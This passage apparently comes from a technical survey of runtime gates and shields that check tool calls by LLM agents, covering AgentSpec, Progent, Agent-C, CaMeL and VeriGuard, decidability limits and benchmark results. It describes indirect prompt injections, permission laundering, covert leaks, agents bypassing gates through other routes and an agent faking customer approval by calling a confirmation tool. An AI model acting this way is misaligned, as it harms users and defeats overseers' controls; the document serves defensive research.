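Correct labels are available for some states. For P2, the gate can compute the totals from the transfers it has allowed. P3 forbids sending after the user revokes access, so the gate needs to know about the revocation, but a user who revokes access by phone may leave no trace in the assistant's log. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies is hard or even undecidable when the agent can observe only part of the state, though one can sometimes compute a cautious shield that permits only some of the safe actions. For P1, which forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, the label depends on what the text means.

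A shield needs a model of the bank, the mail server and every web page the assistant might read. It doesn't need a model of the language model, because the game already lets the agent choose any action. The safest assumption is that any tool can return any text. This adds no restrictions for P2 and P3, since a web page can't move money unless the assistant makes a call. For P1, it restricts the assistant heavily if the shield can't check the text of emails. Any document might contain somebody's home address, so after reading one, the assistant could no longer write to anyone outside the approved list.

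Finally, no shield exists for a state without a safe action. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) solves this by making a HALT action available in every state. A shield that permits only HALT then meets any risk limit, provided the starting state isn't already unsafe, but the paper calls it "safe and useless". The paper's algorithm therefore forbids actions one at a time, choosing whichever gains the most safety relative to the autonomy lost, until the risk is low enough. For the assistant, refusing a call serves as HALT.

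### Texts and their effects

Different texts can have the same effect. A bank may treat "300" and "300.00" as the same amount, and "Anna Bell" and her account number as the same recipient. If a gate limits payments to 500 euros per recipient but identifies recipients by the text of the field, it would allow 500 euros to the name and another 500 to the number. Converting every call to a standard form before checking it would prevent this, and the bank's own software can do that for transfers. No such conversion exists for the body of an email, where a home address can appear in another language, in a riddle or spread over three messages.

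The same text can have different effects in different contexts, and it can be authorized in one but not another. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how agents receive permissions, gives the example of an agent allowed to read email, which may use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password reset links.

Ray built a test of this from 123 tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that encounter hostile instructions. Each task yielded two cases with the same tool call and the same instructions, which came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A gate that receives only the call can't do better than guessing. With the context included, a judge model with three billion parameters gave the unauthorized case the higher risk score in 56.1 percent of pairs, counting ties as half, and one with seven billion did so in 96.7 percent. At least in this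 artificial setting, the information needed to tell the cases apart is therefore in the context rather than the action. None of the three policies covers the source of an instruction either, so the assistant could comply with all of them while paying a thief 400 euros on instructions from a web page.

*SoK* claims that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a program ever stops. This claim is too strong for a deployed agent with a limit on tokens and tool calls, because such an agent always stops. Prediction is still impractical because the number of possible runs is enormous.

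### Harm from several permitted calls

Suppose an assistant is allowed to read a confidential contract, summarize documents and send email. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ChainCaps* that the assistant can pass every permission check for the individual tools and still send a summary of the contract to an outsider. They call this permission laundering. P2 covers one simple case, in which several small transfers add up to a large one, but not five transfers of 400 euros to five accounts that belong to the same person.

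*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability on their own may reach it together, and three capabilities are enough for this if one of them requires the other two. For example, if one agent can look up a customer's address and another can write to outsiders, together they can disclose the address. The paper concludes that better components can't fix the problem, which is right if each agent is checked in isolation. However, a gate that monitors both agents' calls could record the lookup and block the disclosure. This approach is hard to scale because ten agents with 100 states each have $10^{20}$ joint states.

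Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and found that the guarantees of run-time monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. Someone also has to anticipate which combinations of actions are dangerous. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes finding these combinations with hazard analyses from safety engineering, then turning the results into rules at tool boundaries and restrictions on data flow.

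ChainCaps avoids listing combinations by attaching permissions to the data. Every value has a set of permitted destinations, and a value computed from several others gets only the destinations that all of them share, so processing data can never add destinations. If the contract may go to the summarizer and the company archive, and a price list may go to the archive and to customers, a text based on both may go only to the archive.

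The drawback is that a harmless sentence taken from the contract is as restricted as the contract itself. Jiang and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and they limit their claim to explicit data flows that their software can detect. An assistant could disclose information without copying it, for example by emailing an outsider "see you on Tuesday" only when the contract mentioned a takeover.

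### Code as an action

Many agents have a tool that runs code, so a single call can contain thousands of others. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) uses the example of whether an arbitrary program stays within its refund limit, which is close to P2. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide this or any other property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the reason with a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. When that operation is a transfer above the cap, the program complies with P2 only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A gate that read programs and always decided correctly would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question that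 someone could build into a program this way.

Running a program that violates such a rule eventually reveals the violation, but no amount of running proves that a program will never violate it. Pérez-Acle shows that a similar limit applies to every rule about visible behaviour that allows some programs and forbids others. No set of machine-checkable certificates can cover every program in whichever group, allowed or forbidden, includes the program that never does anything. Doing nothing complies with P1, P2 and P3, so for each of these rules it is the compliant programs that can't all be certified.

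A time limit makes it decidable what a program will do, but deciding can still be slow. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Any verdict the checker reaches on such a program before the time limit is wrong, so a checker that is always right needs about as long as running the program would take. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such cases were adversarial rather than typical, so an ordinary code scanner can be useful even though it sometimes errs or gives no verdict.

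The undecidability disappears if the gate checks the program's calls instead of its text. Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will perform a harmful action, but that a monitor can enforce a rule against such actions exactly if it observes every action and can stop each one. For P2, the gate adds up the transfers and blocks the first one that would push the total over the cap, however complicated the loop that produced it.

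*The Two Boundaries* (2026) claims that no run-time monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. This is true only of predicting the action before the program reaches it. Once the program has requested a transfer, for example, the recipient and amount are known, and a monitor can check them with a single addition.

The monitor must cover every route to the outside, because a program that can log in to the bank's website bypasses the gate on `transfer`. Exact enforcement also fails when the violation lies in text that a program hands over, such as a script that another computer will run overnight. Writing a file is harmless in itself, so the gate would have to analyze the script. A second monitor on the other computer would avoid this by checking the script's actions as they happen.

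Another solution is to restrict the programming language. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and Xu (2026) have agents write in a version of Scala in which a program can cause an effect, such as sending an email, only through a variable that grants access to it. The compiler tracks these variables, so it can verify before the program runs that code that handles classified data cannot send anything. By Rice's theorem, such a check has to reject some harmless programs, but Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance.

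### When blocking does harm

Refusing a call never violates the three policies, but it may harm the user. If the rent is 900 euros and the cap is 500, the assistant could pay 500 and then be unable to pay the rest. After a revocation, P3 would stop it from telling the landlord that the account number it sent that morning was wrong. Amer and colleagues argue more generally that a filter that withholds permissible text may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needed.

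Evidence on how blocking actions affects task success is mixed. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested two small models on simulated airline and retail customer service. The gate intercepted up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents succeeded without a violation on fewer than 5 percent of tasks. They recovered from at most 21 percent of blocks, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single study and needs replication. By contrast, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case where a fixed rule check raised task success, because the blocked action would have corrupted the records beyond repair.

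Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 tasks that contained attacks, both with and without a gate. With a three-billion-parameter judge in the gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray attributes the new successes to the agent's reaction to being blocked, though ordinary variation between runs may explain some of them.

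### What a gate can enforce

One can also skip synthesis and ask which policies any gate could enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint by Ray alone, answers this for gates that decide before each action when actions can't be undone. Many of its ingredients are classical, as Ray acknowledges. The theorem requires two properties of a gate:

- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the actions that the gate lets through never violate the policy.
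- **Transparency:** if the proposed sequence complies with the policy, the gate doesn't block or change any part of it.

A good prefix is a finite sequence of actions that can still be continued in a compliant way. The theorem states that a sound and transparent gate exists for a non-empty policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's machinery can recognize the good prefixes. That machinery is a finite automaton extended with storage for data, such as a name, and counters for each recipient. It may also query an oracle with a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and the theorem assumes that the oracle's answers are correct.

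The proof has three parts.

1. If both conditions hold, the gate follows the sequence and blocks any action after which it would no longer be a good prefix. Violating a safety property requires a bad prefix, so no violation occurs. A compliant sequence has only good prefixes, so the gate leaves it alone.
2. Suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence $x$ violates it although every finite beginning of $x$ has a compliant continuation. Let the agent propose the actions of $x$ one after another. At each step, the history and the proposal are the same as in some compliant sequence, so transparency forces the gate to allow the action. The gate therefore lets through all of $x$, and it is not sound.
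3. A sound and transparent gate is itself a recognizer of good prefixes. One feeds it a finite sequence and checks whether it allows every action.

The earlier rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation fails in the second part, where $x$ can be one payment followed by an endless series of web searches. Letting the gate replace actions doesn't help, but a monitor that could hold the payment back and release it together with the confirmation would enforce the rule. In practice, a developer would change the tool, for instance by combining payment and confirmation in a single call.

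The preprint's formal definition of soundness is too weak for its theorem because it requires only that the executed actions contain no bad prefix. The payment rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound and transparent. The proof works if soundness also requires every infinite executed sequence to comply with the policy, which is clearly the intention.

The theorem also assumes that blocking actions can't itself break the rule. If the confirmation has to be among the ten actions after the payment, the rule is a safety property, and the gate can enforce it by allowing nine other actions and then blocking everything except the confirmation. An agent that never confirms is stuck forever, but it hasn't formally violated the rule because it never takes a tenth action. If the deadline is ten minutes instead, it can pass while the gate is blocking actions, so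 the theorem doesn't apply.

Under these assumptions, all three of the assistant's policies are enforceable, but enforcing P1 requires an oracle that recognizes personal data. A learned judge can replace the oracle, but it will make errors, and its error rates are subject to their own statistical limits.

### Checking whether a rule can ever apply

A company that writes rules for its agents will want to check the rules for mistakes before using them. One basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything. For example, a rule against transfers that bring the total above 500 euros and leave it below 300 can never apply, so its author probably mistyped something.

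Ray proves that no program can perform this check for all rule sets if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple computers with two counters. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter or tests it, jumping to another instruction if it is zero and subtracting 1 otherwise. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one ever stops. Ray turns each machine into a rule set in which every action of a certain type executes one instruction, and the rules block the action that would make the machine stop. The rules can therefore block something if and only if the machine stops.

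The gate can still update the counters after each action and block the forbidden one if it comes up. Real counters have a maximum, so the check is decidable in principle, but two 64-bit counters have $2^{128}$ combinations of values.

The check becomes manageable for a restricted class of rules. Counters may only go up, and each test compares one counter, or the counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant. Rules for individual recipients must not refer to one another. Two simplifications then make the problem finite:

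- **Large totals are interchangeable.** With a cap of 500 euros, a total of 501 and a total of 9,000 lead to the same decisions forever, because totals never fall. In whole euros, 502 values are enough.
- **One recipient is enough.** If some sequence of transfers exceeds the cap for Anna, one can delete all transfers to other people and the sequence still exceeds it.

Ray shows that the check is then in PSPACE, meaning it can be done with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set, though it may still take exponential time. The result covers P2, P3, overall quotas and the rule that a user must log in before access.

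Simple rules can violate these restrictions. A rule that subtracts refunds from the total needs a counter that can decrease, and "never pay Anna more than Carl" compares two counters. The difference between two growing totals can rise and fall, and testing whether the totals are equal tests whether that difference is zero. Rules with enough such comparisons can therefore again simulate a Minsky machine.

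### What a finite tool interface restores

Much of the difficulty comes from treating the assistant's output as free text, which a developer can avoid. For example, the developer can restrict the transfer tool to recipients from an address book and amounts in cents. *MENTOR* (2026), which computes shields for agents with tools, applies the same idea to the environment's replies. For every tool that returns natural language, the specification declares a small set of labels, and the shield uses the label instead of the text. The agent and its tools then form a finite game like the one for the car.

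For the assistant, a finite interface makes most of the rules exact, under some conditions:

| Rule | What the gate can check | What must also hold |
|---|---|---|
| P1, approved recipients | The recipient is on the list | Each address belongs to the person listed |
| P1, personal data | Nothing exactly | A judge has to read the text |
| P2 | The day's total for the recipient | One entry per payee, a trusted clock and no other route to the bank |
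| P3 | Whether the user has revoked access | The gate learns of it at once, and no tool sends messages later |

Labels for free text don't remove the problem of meaning, because something still has to read the text and choose the label. Marra, Genevès and colleagues warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that a system may provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user intended if its symbols don't mean what the user thinks they do.

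One can make P1 exact by changing it to forbid sending anything derived from the customer database to an unapproved recipient. Software can enforce this rule by tracking where data came from, as ChainCaps does, without judging any text. But the rule would block a message saying that the company has 4,000 customers, and it would allow the assistant to pass on a friend's home address that the user had typed into the chat.

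## Rule-based gates on tool calls

A gate for the daily cap or for revocation can be a few lines of ordinary code that check each tool call before it runs. It needs no game or learned model, and the same call with the same history always gets the same result. The language model can propose any call, but its reasoning does not affect the check.

### One call through the gate

When the model proposes a tool call, the software that executes calls first passes it to the gate. The gate parses the call into a tool name and typed arguments, and rejects it if an argument is missing or has the wrong type. It then checks the arguments and its own record of earlier calls against its rules, and allows the call, blocks it, replaces it with another action or refers it to a person. A blocked call usually returns an error message to the model, so the model can try something else.

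For the assistant that sends email and money, the cap (P2) and the revocation rule (P3) might look like this, if "send nothing further" covers both email and money:

```
transfer(to, amount):   block if revoked
                        block if amount <= 0
                        block if total[payee(to), today] + amount > 500
send_email(to, body):   block if revoked
```

A short sequence of events on one day shows how the rules work:

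| Event | Gate's record beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer 300 to Anna | Anna 0 | Allow |
| Transfer 250 to Anna | Anna 300 | Block: the total would be 550 |
| Transfer 200 to Anna | Anna 300 | Allow |
| Transfer 400 to Carl | Carl 0 | Allow |
| User revokes access | Not revoked | Record the revocation |
| Transfer 50 to Carl | Carl 400, revoked | Block, although the cap would permit it |
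| Email to Carl | Revoked | Block |

P2 depends on the second line of the rules, although that line is not part of P2. Without it, a call with the amount −400 would lower the running total and allow another 400 euros in transfers. The gate also has to add an amount to the total when it allows the call, before the bank confirms the transfer. Otherwise, if two transfers of 300 euros were proposed at the same moment, the gate would check both against a total of zero. If the bank then rejects a transfer, the gate can subtract the amount.

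### Triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such rules for many kinds of agents. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response:

```
rule @daily_cap
trigger transfer
check exceeds_daily_cap
enforce stop
end
```

Here `exceeds_daily_cap` is a Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far and returns true or false. If a rule lists several conditions, it applies only when all of them are true. The system can then end the run, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan again. In one of the paper's examples, the user has to confirm any transfer to someone outside the family. A payment to Bob goes through without confirmation if Bob is the user's son, but not if the agent has picked a new colleague with the same name.

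AgentSpec hooks into LangChain, a common framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent is about to finish. The checks add only milliseconds of delay.

In the largest experiment, an agent received 750 requests for risky code, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. It planned to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. Wang and colleagues report more than 90 percent, but the counts support that figure only if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks secrets indirectly, for instance through its running time. On inspection, 58 of the 333 flagged programs were harmless.

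The conditions in this experiment check the program's text, so they are approximate, as one would expect from Rice's theorem. For example, a rule that searches for a delete command misses a program that assembles the command from pieces. Wang and colleagues also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that they tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, with a tenth of the cases as examples, the rules caught 87 percent of the risky code.

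A robot agent has simpler actions, such as picking up a mug or pouring from it. One rule permits pouring only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so the agent cannot pour water onto a laptop. Handwritten rules such as this one stopped every hazardous task in the test, while the success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for AgentSpec at moderate risk of bias, a grade they give to studies with curated tests, few domains and no independent replication.

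### Permissions for a single task

AgentSpec lets through every call that no rule catches, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap, and an agent with many tools needs many rules. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) instead blocks every call that no rule explicitly allows. Its rules grant only what the current task requires, a principle known in computer security as least privilege.

A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow `transfer` when the recipient is Anna and the amount is at most 500. The gate checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks the call if none applies. Because no one can write a new policy for every request, a language model drafts one from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

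Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. But one of the messages it reads contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. An attack like this, which places instructions in data that a tool returns, is called an indirect prompt injection. Both the genuine request and the attack reach the policy-drafting model as email text.

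Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, to check whether a policy update would allow any call that the old policy blocked. If it would, the update needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. Otherwise, the update takes effect at once. The set of allowed calls therefore never grows without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

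This guarantee provides limited protection for rules such as P2, because Progent's rules check only the current call and cannot add up transfers. After Anna has received 300 euros, an update could lower her limit to 200 and take effect automatically. But the language model has to propose that update, and failing to do so does not violate monotonic confinement. The limit also has to rise again at midnight, which requires approval.

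Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark from which Ray built his pairs of authorized and unauthorized calls. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work, and plants indirect prompt injections in the tool results while the agent works on an ordinary task. Researchers measure how many user tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without reducing usefulness. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent.

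In these tests the approver accepted every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's verdict therefore blocked none of them, so the 1.0 percent reflects how well GPT-4o writes narrow policies, not what monotonic confinement adds. The first policy alone reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. Refusing all expansions was safer than accepting them all, and human review of the first policy and every expansion brought the rate to zero. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, so this review may be practical if people read the requests carefully.

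### Rules about order

Some policies concern the order of calls, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing such policies. Its rules can require one call to come before or after another and can compare the calls' arguments and results. In the identity example, a rule can require that the check succeeded and returned the customer who owns the order. Rules can also query a tool's data through read-only functions, for instance to check that a refund goes to the original payment method.

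Agent-C checks each call as follows:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments.
2. The software adds the proposed call to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
3. An SMT solver determines whether any continuation of this record satisfies the rules. If so, the tool runs.
4. If not, the model discards the call and generates another. After a set number of failures, it receives an error message.

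With an open-weight model, the software can go back to the start of the call and continue from there. Commercial services don't expose the necessary probabilities, so the software has to prompt those models again. The choice affects task success but not compliance. For an eight-billion-parameter model on retail tasks, going back gave a success rate of 42.1 percent and prompting again gave 36.5 percent, with no violations either way. As with token masks, a model that has to replace its first choice may make a call that is permitted but wrong. The risk is smaller here because the model can reply in plain text instead.

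Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules before a call, it still complies afterwards. They count a record as compliant if some continuation could satisfy the rules, and the solver may assume whatever tool results make that possible. A shield would require a compliant continuation whatever the tools return. The difference matters for rules that use "after", such as a rule that the agent must close every file after opening it. Agent-C allows the agent to open the file because closing it remains possible. Because of the limit on enforcing liveness properties, the agent can still stop without closing the file. The run then ends with an error status, and the theorem about complete runs doesn't cover it.

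The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If someone edits an order between the check and the refund, the solver will have approved the refund based on outdated information.

The experiments used τ-bench, a customer-service simulation with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, in which another language model plays the customer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. "Solved" counts only tasks the agent completed without a violation. DynaGuard is a learned judge.

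| Method | Retail: complied | Retail: solved | Airline: complied | Airline: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from the theorem, as long as the formal rules match the written policy. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and better rules might have closed some of the gap, since AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions with access to the whole run. Agent-C took 44 percent longer per task than the agent without a gate.

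Agent-C also helped stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden action in 29 percent of 17 hostile retail tasks without a gate and in none with Agent-C, and its success rate on ordinary retail tasks rose from 76.5 to 80.5 percent.

Some rules require a customer's approval, but an agent can satisfy them without asking the customer. It only has to call `action_confirmed`, a tool that Kamath and colleagues added to record that the customer has agreed. The software could prevent this by showing the customer a fixed confirmation dialog and recording the answer itself.

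### Tracking where data came from

Rules about the arguments and order of tool calls cannot distinguish an account number the user provided from one found on a stranger's web page. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, records where each value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL combines older methods for tracking information flow with the separation of two language models that Willison proposed in 2023.

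The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second reads untrusted text, such as emails, but cannot call tools. If the user asks the assistant to pay 400 euros of rent to the account in Anna's email, the plan might be:

```
message = read_email(sender="Anna Bell", subject="Rent")
account = extract(message, "account number")
transfer(account, 400)
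```

The `extract` step calls the second model. A hidden sentence in the email, such as "also pay Carl Dorn", can't add a line to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email. But the hidden sentence can still make the second model return the wrong account number.

CaMeL therefore attaches two labels to each value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. The second label works much like the permitted destinations in ChainCaps. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy might accept account numbers only from the user or the address book. It would then block the payment to a thief, but also the payment to Anna's genuine new account, because both numbers came from an email.

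*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, but Shi and colleagues say that it reduces usefulness and requires changes to the agent's internal design. Tasks like the one with Alice's email are difficult for CaMeL because a plan written in advance can't contain steps that the agent learns about only by reading. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Python features in the plan language, such as exceptions that redirect the program, also prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

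FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness and tracks the labels through the agent's operations, but someone must first label the data sources. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to several cooperating agents. If one agent queries a database and reports to a coordinator, injected text reaches both as tool output, so CaMeL prevents it from changing either agent's plan.

These gates don't protect choices among permitted options. If the user asks for a good hotel, a manipulated review can steer the agent towards the attacker's hotel, and the booking looks like any other. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from Progent's scope.

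### How many requirements a rule can check

Researchers choose the examples in papers like these because the rules fit them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a whole policy such rules can enforce. Its review of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security found that 61 percent state no requirements and another 24 percent give only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven benchmarks contain requirements that can be verified from an agent's actions.

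They then went through three policies sentence by sentence, for an airline's customer service, a car's voice assistant and an assistant that handles medical records. After removing sentences that were not requirements on the agent, they judged that ordinary code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records, or 93 of 126 (74 percent) in total. Of those 93, 88 need only simple measures, mainly checks on a call's arguments, along with fixed output formats, confirmation dialogs and prewritten messages. The other five need temporal rules like Agent-C's or information-flow tracking like CaMeL's.

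The 74 percent figure comes from benchmark policies, which may differ from real companies' policies. Language models generated the medical policy because the benchmark had none, and excluding that policy raises the share to 86 percent. The requirements that could not be enforced concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and no exact test can identify an explicit request. A developer could enforce a different rule, such as blocking compensation until the customer types the single word "compensation".

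Hong and colleagues also ran the agents with and without the checks, giving them the full policy in their instructions in both cases. The second column counts tasks with at least one violation of an enforceable requirement. The checks reduce this count to zero by design.

| Test and model | Violations without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
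| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Only the gains on the last two tests are statistically significant, but the results show no sign of the losses in *The Verifier Tax*, where agents rarely recovered from a blocked call. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps by telling the agent what was wrong, so it can correct a step that would otherwise have made the task fail. When simulated users tried to provoke violations in the medical test, GPT-5 without the checks committed a violation in 62 percent of tasks.

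Some checks needed information that the original tools did not take as input. For example, the tool for cancelling a flight took only a ticket number, so Hong and colleagues added the customer's ID, which the gate could compare with the ticket owner's. If the model fills in this ID, it can copy the owner's ID from the booking and pass the check while acting for somebody else, so the ID should come from the customer's login.

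### What the gate has to see

A gate can enforce its rules only on calls that reach it. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access be checked. Progent does not meet this requirement when users install it as a proxy between an agent and its external tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent's code, but it doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those too by adding Progent to the agent's code. Neither version checks the text that the agent shows the user, so an injected instruction can still make the agent give false advice.

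A filter can only check actions that pass through it. OpenAI's reports on its agent incidents in 2026, for example, describe agents that reached outside systems despite restrictions meant to contain them.

Sandboxes, which restrict programs at the operating-system level, can close the other routes. They cannot replace the gate, because a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email containing stolen data, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out. The two work best together, with the sandbox blocking every direct connection to the bank and the mail server so that the agent can reach them only through the gated tools.

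The gate also relies on each tool matching its description. If `transfer` accepts an undocumented second recipient in its comment field, the cap no longer holds. Most of the attacks that succeeded against Progent on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, so the policy writer allowed them. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, because a click at a given point on the screen may open a menu or send money. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that such rules suit tools with well-defined effects but do not suit many agents that use browsers, phones or whole computers.

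Finally, the rules have to be complete. At software companies, developers usually decide what permissions a program needs, but a personal agent may have only a user, who describes the task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Companies tend to have their requirements in writing, in handbooks and terms of service, but not in a form that a gate can execute.

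## Turning written policies into shields

A travel policy or an employee handbook mixes rules with definitions, reasons and exceptions, and its writers expect people to fill in what it leaves out. Turning such a document into a working shield takes five steps. Suppose the document contains the sentence "Refunds above 100 euros need a manager's approval."

1. Extract the requirement. A person or a language model picks the sentence out of the surrounding text and finds out who counts as a manager.
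2. Formalize it. For every refund $r$ above 100 euros, the rule becomes $\neg pay(r)\ W\ approve(r)$.
3. Test the formula by comparing its verdicts on sample runs with those of somebody who knows the policy.
4. Ground the text that arrives at run time. If a manager writes "fine by me once the receipt is in", the shield needs to know whether $approve(r)$ is now true.
5. Deliver the verdict to the agent, which then has to find a permitted way to finish its task.

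A mistake in the second step distorts every later check of that rule, unlike a mistake in the fourth, which affects one run at a time.

### Robots with a list of prohibitions

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) applied an early version of the whole sequence to household robots controlled by GPT-4. A person writes constraints in English, for example that the robot must turn on the coffee machine before it picks up the book. A language model matches the phrases to a fixed vocabulary and produces the formula $\neg grabbed(book)\ W\ on(coffee\_machine)$. An expert checks each formula, and software combines them into one automaton that rejects any action that would break a constraint.

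Yang and colleagues noticed that rejecting an action achieves little by itself, because the model's probabilities stay the same and its next proposal tends to resemble the last. Their system therefore adds an error message that names the broken constraint and explains how the action violates it. A language model writes this message, but only the automaton decides which actions to reject.

The system was tested on simulated household tasks with one to five constraints each. One set of constraints covered only the order in which the robot enters rooms, and the other also covered how it handles objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

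| Agent | Rooms: succeeded | Rooms: safe | Objects: succeeded | Objects: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Automaton, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Automaton, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The last two rows differ because of translation errors. Wrong formulas let some violations through and also stopped the robot from doing permitted things, so both rates fell. Current models would probably follow constraints in a prompt better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The simulator made the fourth step trivial because it reported the exact location and state of every object.

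### Checking code, with and without a proof

For software agents, a language model can write the check as a program. *GuardAgent* (2024) describes a second agent that reads a safety request, plans the check using stored examples, then writes and runs the code. With four different language models, this agent was over 98 percent accurate on EICU-AC, a test of who may see which hospital records, and over 83 percent accurate on Mind2Web-SC, a test of rules that restrict what certain users may do on websites. Running code is more predictable than asking a model for a verdict, but code can run successfully without correctly expressing the rule.

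*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. A language model turns the request into a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. The system asks the user about ambiguous points or, if nobody is available, picks the most plausible reading. Once the function passes generated tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the postconditions will hold after the function runs whenever the preconditions held before. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and tries again.

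For the daily cap of 500 euros per recipient, a correct postcondition states that the function returns "allow" only if the day's total plus the new amount is at most 500. The model might omit the running total and require only that the new amount be at most 500, in both the postcondition and the code. Nagini would then prove the function correct, and the gate would allow two transfers of 300 euros to the same person on the same day. The proof shows only that the model's code satisfies the postcondition the model wrote. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check whether both match the request.

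The proof also doesn't cover whether the function's arguments are accurate. At run time, another language model call extracts them from the agent's prompt, its output and the available context, which may include text that an attacker planted. If that call extracts 3,000 euros as 300, the verified function checks the wrong amount and may approve an action that the policy forbids.

With GPT-4o, VeriGuard classified every case in EICU-AC correctly. On Mind2Web-SC, it missed 1 percent of violations, compared with 20 percent for GuardAgent with GPT-4. However, about 9 percent of the actions VeriGuard blocked there were permitted, while GuardAgent blocked only violations. On ASB, one of the benchmarks used for Progent, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four agent models.

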